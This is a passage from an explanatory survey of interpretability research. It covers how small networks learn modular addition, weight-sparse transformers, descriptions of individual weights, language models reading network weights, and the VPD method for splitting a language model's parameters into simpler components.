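Some of the replacements did better than the original. This is strong evidence that the network's accuracy comes from the waves, but it also means that the account is inexact, because the network also contains small leftovers that make its predictions slightly worse.

Knowing the algorithm also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much earlier versions of the network relied on the five key frequencies. This reliance began to grow after about 1,400 passes through the data, but performance on unseen pairs improved only after about 9,400. The network was gradually building the general algorithm while it seemed to be learning nothing new. However, the researchers could identify the key frequencies only from the finished network, so they could not have used this measure to predict when performance would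 improve. Four more networks, trained from different random starting values, used the same algorithm but with different sets of only three or four frequencies.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The periodic embeddings were the first clue to the algorithm, but they fit more than one. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one that always attended equally to both numbers. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first used the algorithm above, which they call the Clock, and the second used a different one, the Pizza.

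The Pizza starts by averaging the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}2\big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}2,\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}2\Big).$$

The average lies inside the circle, on a line whose direction depends only on *a* + *b*. The network has to find out which line it is on, much as one might ask which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on. To do this it needs absolute values, which an MLP can calculate easily, and the approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$. The logits of the two algorithms differ by one factor:

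$$\text{Clock: }\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}2\big)\big|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

On a 12-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases, while the Pizza gives it 0.97 for 6 + 7 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3. If the two numbers are opposite each other, like 1 and 7, their average is at the centre of the circle and gives the Pizza no information about the sum. The network makes up for this by using several circles. With only one circle left, its accuracy was 32.8%.

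Zhong and colleagues used this extra factor to tell the algorithms apart. When they isolated a single circle in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. They also compared the gradients of a logit with respect to the two input embeddings. These gradients should be the same in the Pizza, which uses only the sum of the embeddings, and should usually differ in the Clock, which multiplies them. The gradients' average similarity was 99% in the network with constant attention and 33% in the one with ordinary attention.

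Attention mattered because it lets a network multiply two inputs together. To see how much, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with the attention pattern

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J,$$

where *M* is the usual pattern, *J* is a table of ones, and α ranges from 0 to 1. Networks with a low α mostly had the signs of the Pizza, and those with a high α had the signs of the Clock, with a fairly sharp change in between. Wider networks needed a higher α before they switched, probably because width helps the MLP more than it helps attention. These results cover only the networks with circular embeddings, which were 34% of the one-layer networks and 6–12% of the deeper ones. Most of the others remain unexplained, although they all solved the task.

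McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the two algorithms are versions of a single method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each frequency in the network narrows the answer down to a set of roughly equivalent numbers, and the correct answer is the one that belongs to every set. They also predicted from this account that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and found that it does.

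In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and conclude that the Clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They looked at the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency together in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In the supposed Clock network, these inputs formed a filled disc, as expected for the Pizza, instead of a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results with either kind of attention.

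Both sides agree about the circular embeddings and the waves in the logits, so they disagree only about the middle of the network. Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for products of waves in their own network's attention heads, and the new results come from networks with a different modulus and different training settings. Still, researchers were disputing a step in one of the best-understood transformers almost three years after its algorithm appeared to be known.

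### Obstacles in ordinary language models

Modular addition avoids most of the difficulties of reading a language model's weights, one of which is superposition. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the hypothesis that an ordinary network approximates a much larger network with far fewer connections per unit. Suppose a network has to store three features in two dimensions and places them 120° apart. If a neuron's input weights point exactly along the first feature, it responds to that feature with a strength of 1 and to each of the others with −0.5. These unwanted connections can do little harm if the features rarely occur together. But someone who reads the weights sees three connections and can't tell from the weights alone that only one is useful.

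The coordinates of the residual stream are also arbitrary. Take any rotation *R* and replace every matrix *W* that writes to the stream with *WR*, and every matrix that reads from it with $R^{\top}W$. The residual stream changes from *x* to *xR*, but each reading matrix undoes the rotation:

$$(xR)(R^{\top}W)=xW.$$

A transformer's residual stream can be rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. If the normalisation step treats all directions alike, every attention weight, neuron activation and logit stays the same, although almost every number in those matrices changes. A single entry in one of them therefore has no fixed meaning. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, and they may be more useful units than many researchers have assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that describing a computation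 with MLP neurons takes no more units than describing it with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

Nanda and colleagues avoided the problem by expressing everything in terms of tokens. Their 113 numbers lie on a circle, so there was an obvious set of waves to try. Even in arithmetic, the right waves can be hard to find. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they appeared this way because they were analysed with the waves for addition. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. If we order the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain and the algorithm turns out to be addition again. English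 words have no known ordering of this kind.

The other two obstacles both make a weight's effect depend on the input. If a neuron sets negative totals to zero, a large input weight may have no effect on its output for one prompt and its full effect for the next. The weights also don't show which inputs occur. A matrix may respond strongly to a direction that never appears in the residual stream, and that response has no effect on the network's behaviour.

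Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, had to deal with this when they approximated a matrix *W* by a product *AB* of two matrices made mostly of zeros. The error could be measured in two ways:

$$\lVert W-AB\rVert^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb E_h\lVert hW-hAB\rVert^2,$$

where *h* is an activation vector from real text. The first needs only the weights, but it gives equal importance to every direction, including those that the model hardly ever uses. Yan and colleagues therefore normally use the second. Nanda and colleagues could simply test all 12,769 inputs, but a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already has 125 trillion possible prompts of three tokens.

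### Bilinear MLPs

It is possible to remove the difficulty with nonlinear functions by designing the MLP differently. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) study bilinear MLPs, which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, list among the attempts to extract circuits from weight matrices. Each neuron in a bilinear MLP calculates two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them together, with no other nonlinear function. If *U* and *V* contain the weights for the two sums and *O* is the output matrix, then output *m* is

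$$y_m=\sum_n (xU)_n(xV)_n\,O_{nm}=\sum_{i,j}B^{(m)}_{ij}\,x_ix_j,\qquad B^{(m)}_{ij}=\sum_n U_{in}V_{jn}O_{nm}.$$

The numbers $B^{(m)}_{ij}$ depend only on the parameters, so each one measures how much a pair of input features affects the output for every input, whereas the effect of a weight in an ordinary MLP depends on which neurons are active.

For example, step 2 of the Clock computes $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ from the input $x=(\cos w_ka,\ \sin w_ka,\ \cos w_kb,\ \sin w_kb)$. One bilinear neuron can multiply the first and third entries, another can multiply the second and fourth, and subtracting the second product from the first gives the result. The table *B* then has 1 for the first pair, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others, so we can read the trigonometric identity directly from it.

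For larger inputs, we can average $B_{ij}$ and $B_{ji}$ to make the table symmetric and then split it into eigenvectors $q_r$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_r$:

$$y_m=\sum_r\lambda_r\,(x\cdot q_r)^2.$$

If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few directions summarise almost everything the layer does to that output. Nothing guarantees this, and with 512 inputs there are 131,328 different pairs for each output. The coordinates of the residual stream are still arbitrary, and features can still overlap. The formulas also grow quickly as layers are stacked, since two consecutive bilinear layers already involve products of four inputs. The method works only on models trained with bilinear layers, not on existing models with ordinary MLPs.

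### Transformers with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead changed the training so that most of the weights are exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them. Sparsity also makes the individual dimensions meaningful, because rotating the residual stream would fill in the zeros. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* argues that the main advantage is certainty that there are no interference weights, the unwanted connections that superposition creates.

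They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

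One circuit with only nine connections decides whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. In the first MLP, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The neurons and head channels involved have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit without knowing the task.

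A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the previous tokens, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also got the model to close a flat list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. These results are some of the best evidence for the explanation, because it predicted errors on inputs that had not been used to find the circuit.

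The explanation of this second circuit is less self-contained than that of the first. The circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some smaller parts that the explanation omits have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task. They needed about a day of work to interpret each of the three circuits they studied by hand, which they had chosen because they looked simple.

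Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

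They also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained a sparse model to match an ordinary model that was already trained, and trained "bridges" to translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A similar test with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. These are only two hand-picked cases, but they suggest that the models may share some mechanisms.

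The small circuits may also not describe what the sparse models really do. Drori (2026) reproduced the main results in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, but argues that the circuits differ from the model's true computations. This can in principle happen because the search looks for any small set of units that does well on the task, and such a set may work differently on its own than inside the full model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that fixing units at their averages is an imperfect test. The bracket circuit has support beyond this test, because the errors predicted from it appeared in the full model.

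### Describing one weight at a time

All of these circuits start with a task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore asked whether a short description could say when a single weight matters across all the text that a model was trained on. They automated the work in three steps:

1. They set one nonzero MLP weight to zero, ran the model on a body of text, and recorded where its predictions changed most.
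2. They showed these places to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. A rule might pick out every token that is "import" or "from", for example.
3. They scored each rule by switching the weight back on only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not.

Let $L_0$ be the loss of the original model and $L_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. If $L_f$ is the loss when the weight is active only where rule *f* applies, then

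$$\text{recovery}(f)=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0}.$$

The inverse is the same quantity with the weight active only where the rule does *not* apply. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and must be at least 0.75. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the increase is only 0.0001 with the weight active only where the rule applies, and 0.0009 with it active only where the rule does not, then recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.1 and the score is 0.9. A rule may apply to at most half of all tokens, because a rule that nearly always applied would restore the weight's effect without explaining anything. Under this limit, a random rule should score at most about 0.5.

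With 100 attempts per weight, some rules will fit the original text by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested the best rule on new text. For the strictest measure, the robust rate, they used ten separate samples and counted a weight only if its average score was high enough and reliably better than that of an uninterpretable weight. These are the shares of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

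| Model | Same text | New text | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (short stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (short stories) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models from Drori give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. In that pair, sparsity raised the share of weights that passed the robust test from 1.5% to 9.6%. Part of the gap may come from measurement, since single weights in dense models usually have tiny effects that are hard to separate from noise. But the sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. About a quarter of the most influential weights in the sparse models passed the robust test.

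Single weights sometimes gave more detail than neurons. One neuron in the Python model is active mainly on numbers, but its nine nonzero input weights had different rules, including separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speech has some weights that respond to words such as "said" and "whispered", and others that reduce its activation on verbs of thinking such as "believed".

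The rates depend on the method as well as the model. When a different language model wrote the rules, the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The rules can refer only to nearby tokens, so they cannot describe any weight that depends on meaning or distant context. For one weight in the quotation-mark circuit, the best score rose from −0.98 with rules about the current token alone to 0.83 with rules that also covered the previous eight tokens. The true share of weights with a simple description may therefore be higher than the table suggests. Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights tested in each model have no reliable description yet.

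Even a successful rule explains only when a weight matters. Knowing that a weight affects predictions at "import" doesn't tell us what information it uses, what it passes on or which other weights it works with. We couldn't combine thousands of such rules to calculate the model's next prediction. The very low rates in dense models also suggest that single weights are the wrong unit to study there, which is one reason other researchers try to split the parameters into learned components.

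### Language models that read weights as text

Language models can also try to read a network's weights. According to Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights and name the game it had been trained to play. GPT-6 Astra also raised a small language model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights.

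In November 2026, Ahmed tested whether this kind of reading depends on following the computation or on recognising familiar networks. He gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each. Claude had no tools and did not know what the images showed. It was good at local calculations. Ahmed had stopped one network after three training updates, and Claude correctly inferred the number of updates from a running average that shrinks by a known factor each time. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, it found that the last layer separates four of the outputs from the other six, a split that matches the vehicle and animal classes.

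Claude's conclusions about meaning were much less reliable. It named CIFAR-10 correctly, but it also gave that answer for three networks trained on photographs of fast food. It said that a 99.57% accurate network trained on satellite images classified animals, and it labelled the output for trees "frog". In the most informative test, Ahmed changed the order of the outputs in a CIFAR-10 network. Claude used the weights to find the four vehicle outputs in their new positions, but it named them from its memory of the standard order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

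Most of these results come from a single run, and no one could be expected to trace a computation through 125,000 weights without a calculator. Ahmed didn't ask Claude to work out the output for a particular image, which would have tested tracing more directly. The results therefore don't show that language models can't trace a computation, especially with tools. They also don't contradict GPT-6 Astra's successful edits, although an edit can improve a network without the editor understanding why. Ahmed also cites Weight Oracles, language models that other researchers trained specifically to read weights. With an external program doing part of the arithmetic, these models simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy, although simulating a network is not the same as explaining it.

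## Splitting a network's parameters into simpler components

Single weights in ordinary language models rarely have a simple description, and one neuron or head may take part in several unrelated computations. Some researchers therefore use an optimisation procedure to choose the units. It splits the network's parameters into parameter components, simpler pieces that add up to the original parameters, and trains each piece to have one role.

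### Why parameters instead of activations

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders also get their units by training, but they describe activations. *Paper Summary*, the interpretability company Goodfire's outline of its own research, points out that activations are the inputs and outputs of a model's computations, not the computations themselves. A transcoder learns a new function that maps an MLP's inputs to approximations of its outputs. This function is usually much wider than the MLP and may have different nonlinear units, so it can produce similar outputs by a different computation.

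*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes two practical problems with this. It is hard to know which parameters to edit to change a behaviour, and hard to predict what the model will do on text unlike the text already studied. Parameter components avoid the mismatch because every combination of them is a possible set of parameters for the original network, with the same heads and nonlinear functions. The method also works the same way in attention layers and MLPs. A component can span several heads, which is useful if many natural units of attention do too, as experiments by Jermyn and colleagues suggest.

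The method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input. This is often plausible, because the same weight can affect the output on one input and not on another. If a network used all its mechanisms on every input, there would be nothing for the method to separate.

### Four requirements for a decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues want a decomposition to meet four requirements:

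1. The components add up to the original parameters.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any particular input.
3. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output on that input unchanged.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

Without the fourth requirement, the whole network could count as a single component. The third is the least obvious. Bushnaq and colleagues show with a counterexample that a simpler requirement, that the output stays the same when we remove all the unneeded components at once, is too weak. For each input in the data, we could make up a component that produces the right output by itself, and declare it needed only for that input. The result would be a giant lookup table, which we could build without looking inside the network.

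Suppose a network has just two parameters, (1, 1), so it adds its two input numbers. It outputs 3 for both (1, 2) and (2, 1). A decomposition could act as a lookup table, using the component (3, 0) for the first input and (0, 3) for the second, since 3 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 3 and 0 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 3. A filler component, (−2, −2), brings the total back to (1, 1) and never counts as needed. Each input then needs only one component, which gives the right output on its own. But neither of these two components has much to do with addition, and on a new input such as (1, 1), the first gives 3 instead of 2. The third requirement rules this decomposition out because removing only the filler changes the output for (1, 2) from 3 to 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 9.

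The same requirement lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs into broader ones. If one set of components is enough for one input and another is enough for a second, the two sets together must work for both. In the lookup table, the combined set gives 9 for both inputs.

The stricter test also counts components as needed when they cancel each other out. Two components may push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both leaves it unchanged but removing only one changes it. The weaker test could count both as unneeded.

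### From APD to VPD

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) summarises the three main versions of the method. Braun and colleagues introduced the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each APD component was as large as the whole network, so a hundred components took a hundred times as much memory as the network itself. APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered on a given input.

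Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) followed in June 2025. It needed less compute because it split each matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. It also replaced the gradient estimates with a test, removing random amounts of the pieces that seemed unneeded and checking whether the output changed.

SPD worked well on toy networks whose correct decomposition was known. One of these networks compresses five inputs, which are rarely active together, into two numbers. It passes these numbers through a matrix that leaves them unchanged, then expands them back to five. The compressing matrix has rank 2, so two pieces could reproduce it, but most inputs would then need both. SPD handles this superposition by splitting the matrix into five pieces, one for each input. It splits the middle matrix into two pieces that every input needs and that are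 meaningful only when added together.

When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model using random removals, they could still find particular removals of supposedly unneeded pieces that made the output worse than random guessing. In May 2026 they published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which trains the pieces against removals chosen to damage the output and penalizes pieces that combine unrelated roles. It was the first version of the method to decompose a whole language model.

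### How VPD works

VPD starts by writing each matrix *W* of the trained network as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder:

$$W=\sum_c v_c^{\top}u_c+\Delta.$$

If *x* is the vector that enters the matrix, piece *c* adds $(x\cdot v_c)\,u_c$ to the output, which is $u_c$ scaled by how far *x* points in the direction $v_c$. The number of pieces can exceed the rank of *W*. The remainder Δ makes the sum equal *W* exactly, and by definition it is never needed for the network's computation.

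The second part of VPD is a separate network that predicts which pieces the original network needs. It takes as input the activations that enter every matrix, at every position in the text, and gives each piece a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each position. A value of 1 means that removing the piece would change the output, and 0 means that removing it should not. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, this predictor has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model they used it on. The decomposition therefore shows which pieces matter on an input, but why they matter there is partly hidden inside a larger network that nobody has explained.

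Next, VPD tests the predictions by multiplying each piece by a factor

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1.$$

If the importance $g_c$ is 1, the factor is always 1 and the piece is unchanged. If $g_c$ is 0, the factor can be anything from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is 0.3 and $r_c$ is 0.5, the factor is 0.65. The remainder Δ counts as a piece with an importance of 0, so the test can remove it too. The output probabilities should stay close to those of the original network whatever the values of $r_c$.

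Nobody can check every combination of values, so VPD uses one random set and another that a second optimiser adjusts to make the output as wrong as possible. To save computation, this optimiser carries its values over from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times at each training step.

Training changes the pieces and the importance predictor together to reduce a loss with five terms:

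$$\mathcal L=0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}+0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{rand}}+0.0002\,\mathcal L_{\text{few}}+0.0001\,\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}+10^{7}\,\mathcal L_{\Delta}.$$

The first two terms measure how far the output probabilities move under adversarial and random removal, as a KL divergence. $\mathcal L_{\Delta}$ is the average squared size of the entries of Δ, and it keeps the remainder from doing any real work. The other two terms are

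$$\mathcal L_{\text{few}}=\frac1N\sum_c s_c,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{freq}}=\frac1N\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c),\qquad s_c=\sum_{n=1}^{N}g_{n,c}^{\,p},$$

where *n* runs over the *N* token positions in a batch and *c* over the pieces of all the matrices. $\mathcal L_{\text{few}}$ is low when the network needs few pieces. The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum at first but about 0.40 at the end, so the predictor eventually has to mark a marginal piece as completely unneeded to save much.

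The loss includes $\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}$ because a rank-one piece can still have two unrelated roles. Suppose the network needs such a piece at eight positions, four for each role. Splitting it into one piece for each role leaves $\mathcal L_{\text{few}}$ unchanged, since the total is still eight. But $\mathcal L_{\text{freq}}$, before division by *N*, falls from 8 × log₂ 9 ≈ 25.4 to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6. Bushnaq and colleagues give an argument from information theory for this formula, but they chose it largely by trial and error, and they say the field has no general measure of how simple a piece is. Some of their decompositions still contained pieces with two roles.

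### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a transformer with four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. They had trained it on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices but left out the embedding and unembedding, so the decomposition covers about 28 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 were live at the end, meaning their average importance was more than one in a million. On average, the model needed 205 of the live pieces, or 2.1%, at each position.

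The first check is whether the model still predicts text well with some of the pieces removed. These are the losses, with the remainder Δ left out in every row after the first:

| Pieces in use | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
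| Each piece multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Pretraining compute recovered compares a damaged model with earlier versions of the original. A value of 11.8% means the damaged model predicts text only as well as the original did after 11.8% of its training. The percentages look much worse than the losses because most of the improvement happens early in training, and later gains are small and take a lot of compute. But these later gains probably include much of what makes a model's behaviour interesting, and the pieces that VPD marks as needed don't fully reproduce them. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10%, for a version of GPT-4 in which a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features replaced the activations of one layer. VPD did about as well with a whole model, but a much smaller one, and the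 comparison assumes both models used their training compute equally efficiently.

Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. One value piece matters on words such as "and", "or" and "but", and another on words about time, such as "December" and "2002". To test this more systematically, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a piece mattered and one on which it didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, the model did about as well as it did with features from ordinary transcoders.

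### Attention behaviours that span several heads

VPD treats the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, and does the same with the keys. The direction that a query piece writes therefore has a separate section for each head. If $u^h$ is the section for head *h*, the head's query-key matrix is

$$W^h_{QK}=\sum_c\sum_{c'}v_c^{\top}\,\big(u_c^h\cdot u_{c'}^h\big)\,v_{c'},$$

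where *c* runs over the query pieces and *c′* over the key pieces. The number in brackets shows how strongly a pair of pieces interacts in that head. In this model it also depends on the distance between the two positions, because the model rotates its queries and keys according to position. Kamath and colleagues also split attention scores into pairs, but their pairs consist of features in the activations, while these are parts of the matrices themselves.

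Bushnaq and colleagues examined three behaviours in the second attention layer. The first is attention to recent tokens, especially the previous one. One head does this most, but others do it too, and a single pair of pieces, one query and one key, seems to be responsible in all of them. The model needs the query piece at 96.7% of positions and the key piece at 99.8%, and the pair raises attention scores most at short distances. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the other query pieces made little difference.

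The same query piece also interacts with a key piece that matters mostly on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Some heads attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and one attends to boundaries much further back.

The third behaviour is more selective. One query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually affects the output only when "it", "there" or a similar word came earlier, as in "there is a problem". This piece acts mainly in one head and more weakly in a second. It sometimes wrongly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

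The evidence is strongest for the first behaviour, where removing one piece had the predicted effect across heads. Most query and key pieces have sizeable entries in several heads, but this alone doesn't prove that the heads share a computation. The researchers also drew attribution graphs for single predictions. One graph contained 150 pieces, or six when they tested the removals less strictly.

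### Editing emoticons

If a piece reads one direction and writes another, editing only the direction it writes should change how the model responds to something without changing how the model recognises it. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a piece in the third layer that matters mainly on the characters that form an emoticon's eyes, such as the colon in ":)", but usually not on colons elsewhere. They replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the logit of "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

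They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to a matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA caused fewer unwanted changes than the manual edit in the text around emoticons, but more in text generally. With 947 examples, LoRA caused fewer in both. The researchers had picked this task because a few pieces seemed to handle it almost exclusively, and they used the first editing method they tried. The edit is good evidence that the piece detects emoticons, but much weaker evidence of what the piece originally wrote, because the researchers overwrote that half of it.

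### How much removal a decomposition should withstand

The decomposition does worst on the third requirement. To test it, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful way to remove pieces that VPD had classified as unneeded. The output's KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Removing only the supposedly unneeded pieces can therefore severely damage the model's predictions.

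Part of this may be unavoidable. In a network with superposition, pieces that aren't doing anything useful on an input still add a little noise. Suppose 1,000 of them each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some number. The additions mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.3. But removing only the roughly 500 negative ones leaves a total of about 5. We would probably still want to call these pieces unneeded, so a decomposition that withstood every possible removal might have to include far too many pieces.

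The test uses the same removals on a batch of 128 texts, instead of new ones for each text, because Bushnaq and colleagues want to detect systematic flaws rather than find removals that exploit the noise in one input. The result at 320 steps is more worrying because the removals did their damage across the whole batch. However, the search could adjust nearly 39,000 values, so it may have partly fitted the noise in those texts.

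Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which removals someone would want to make. For example, a person who wants a model to forget biology would remove the pieces that matter on biology texts and expect the model to behave the same on other texts. That set of pieces is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated input. If the decomposition withstands removals of this kind, its failure on carefully chosen ones may not matter much in practice. They also think that better training could make it substantially more robust.

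This standard is sensible for editing but less satisfactory for explanation, because the researchers hope to explain the whole model by combining explanations of single inputs. They say it is unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for that.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model and used them to replace all four MLPs at once. Some transcoders imitated one layer each, and others were cross-layer transcoders like the ones Ameisen and colleagues used for their attribution graphs. VPD increased the prediction loss less than the transcoders did for a given number of active units, whether counted per matrix or per MLP, and for a given total number of active parameters.

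But this comparison favoured VPD, which had trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders had trained to match the activations of each layer. The researchers therefore trained more transcoders on the final output. They also varied what each transcoder received as input. It could be the original model's activations, or activations that already contained the errors of the transcoders in earlier layers. These are the increases in loss when they replaced all four MLPs, with the best result given where training and testing matched:

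| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on activations with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Single-layer transcoders trained on activations with earlier errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's advantage disappears when the transcoders are tested under the conditions they were trained for. VPD performs about equally well under those conditions and the ones the transcoders weren't trained for. A transcoder that had learned what its MLP does should also do well under both, so the large failures outside the training conditions suggest that these transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's errors. A good score on the task a replacement was trained for is therefore weak evidence that it works like the original.

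VPD also avoids feature splitting, in which a larger transcoder breaks one general feature into several narrow ones. When the researchers compared transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 features per layer, 57.0% of the smaller one's features had more than one match in the larger. The figure was 2.7% for two VPD runs, one allowed half the usual number of pieces and the other four times the usual number. The number of live pieces also stayed about the same however many were allowed. The third requirement explains this result, because narrow duplicates of a piece would interfere with one another whenever the test left several of them switched on.

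Ordinary transcoders were more reproducible than VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues ran each method several times from different random starting values and matched each unit to its closest counterpart in another run. The average similarity, where 1 means identical directions, was 0.81 for single-layer transcoders trained on activations and 0.61 for cross-layer ones. For VPD, it was 0.48 for the directions that pieces write and 0.52 for those they read. Transcoders trained on the final output scored even lower, at 0.44 and 0.35, so training on the output probably accounts for much of the difference. The researchers are unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

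### Decomposing only what a task uses

VPD takes a lot of compute, and the largest current models are thousands of times bigger than the one it has decomposed. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey presented a version that needs less compute and finds only the pieces a model uses on chosen inputs.

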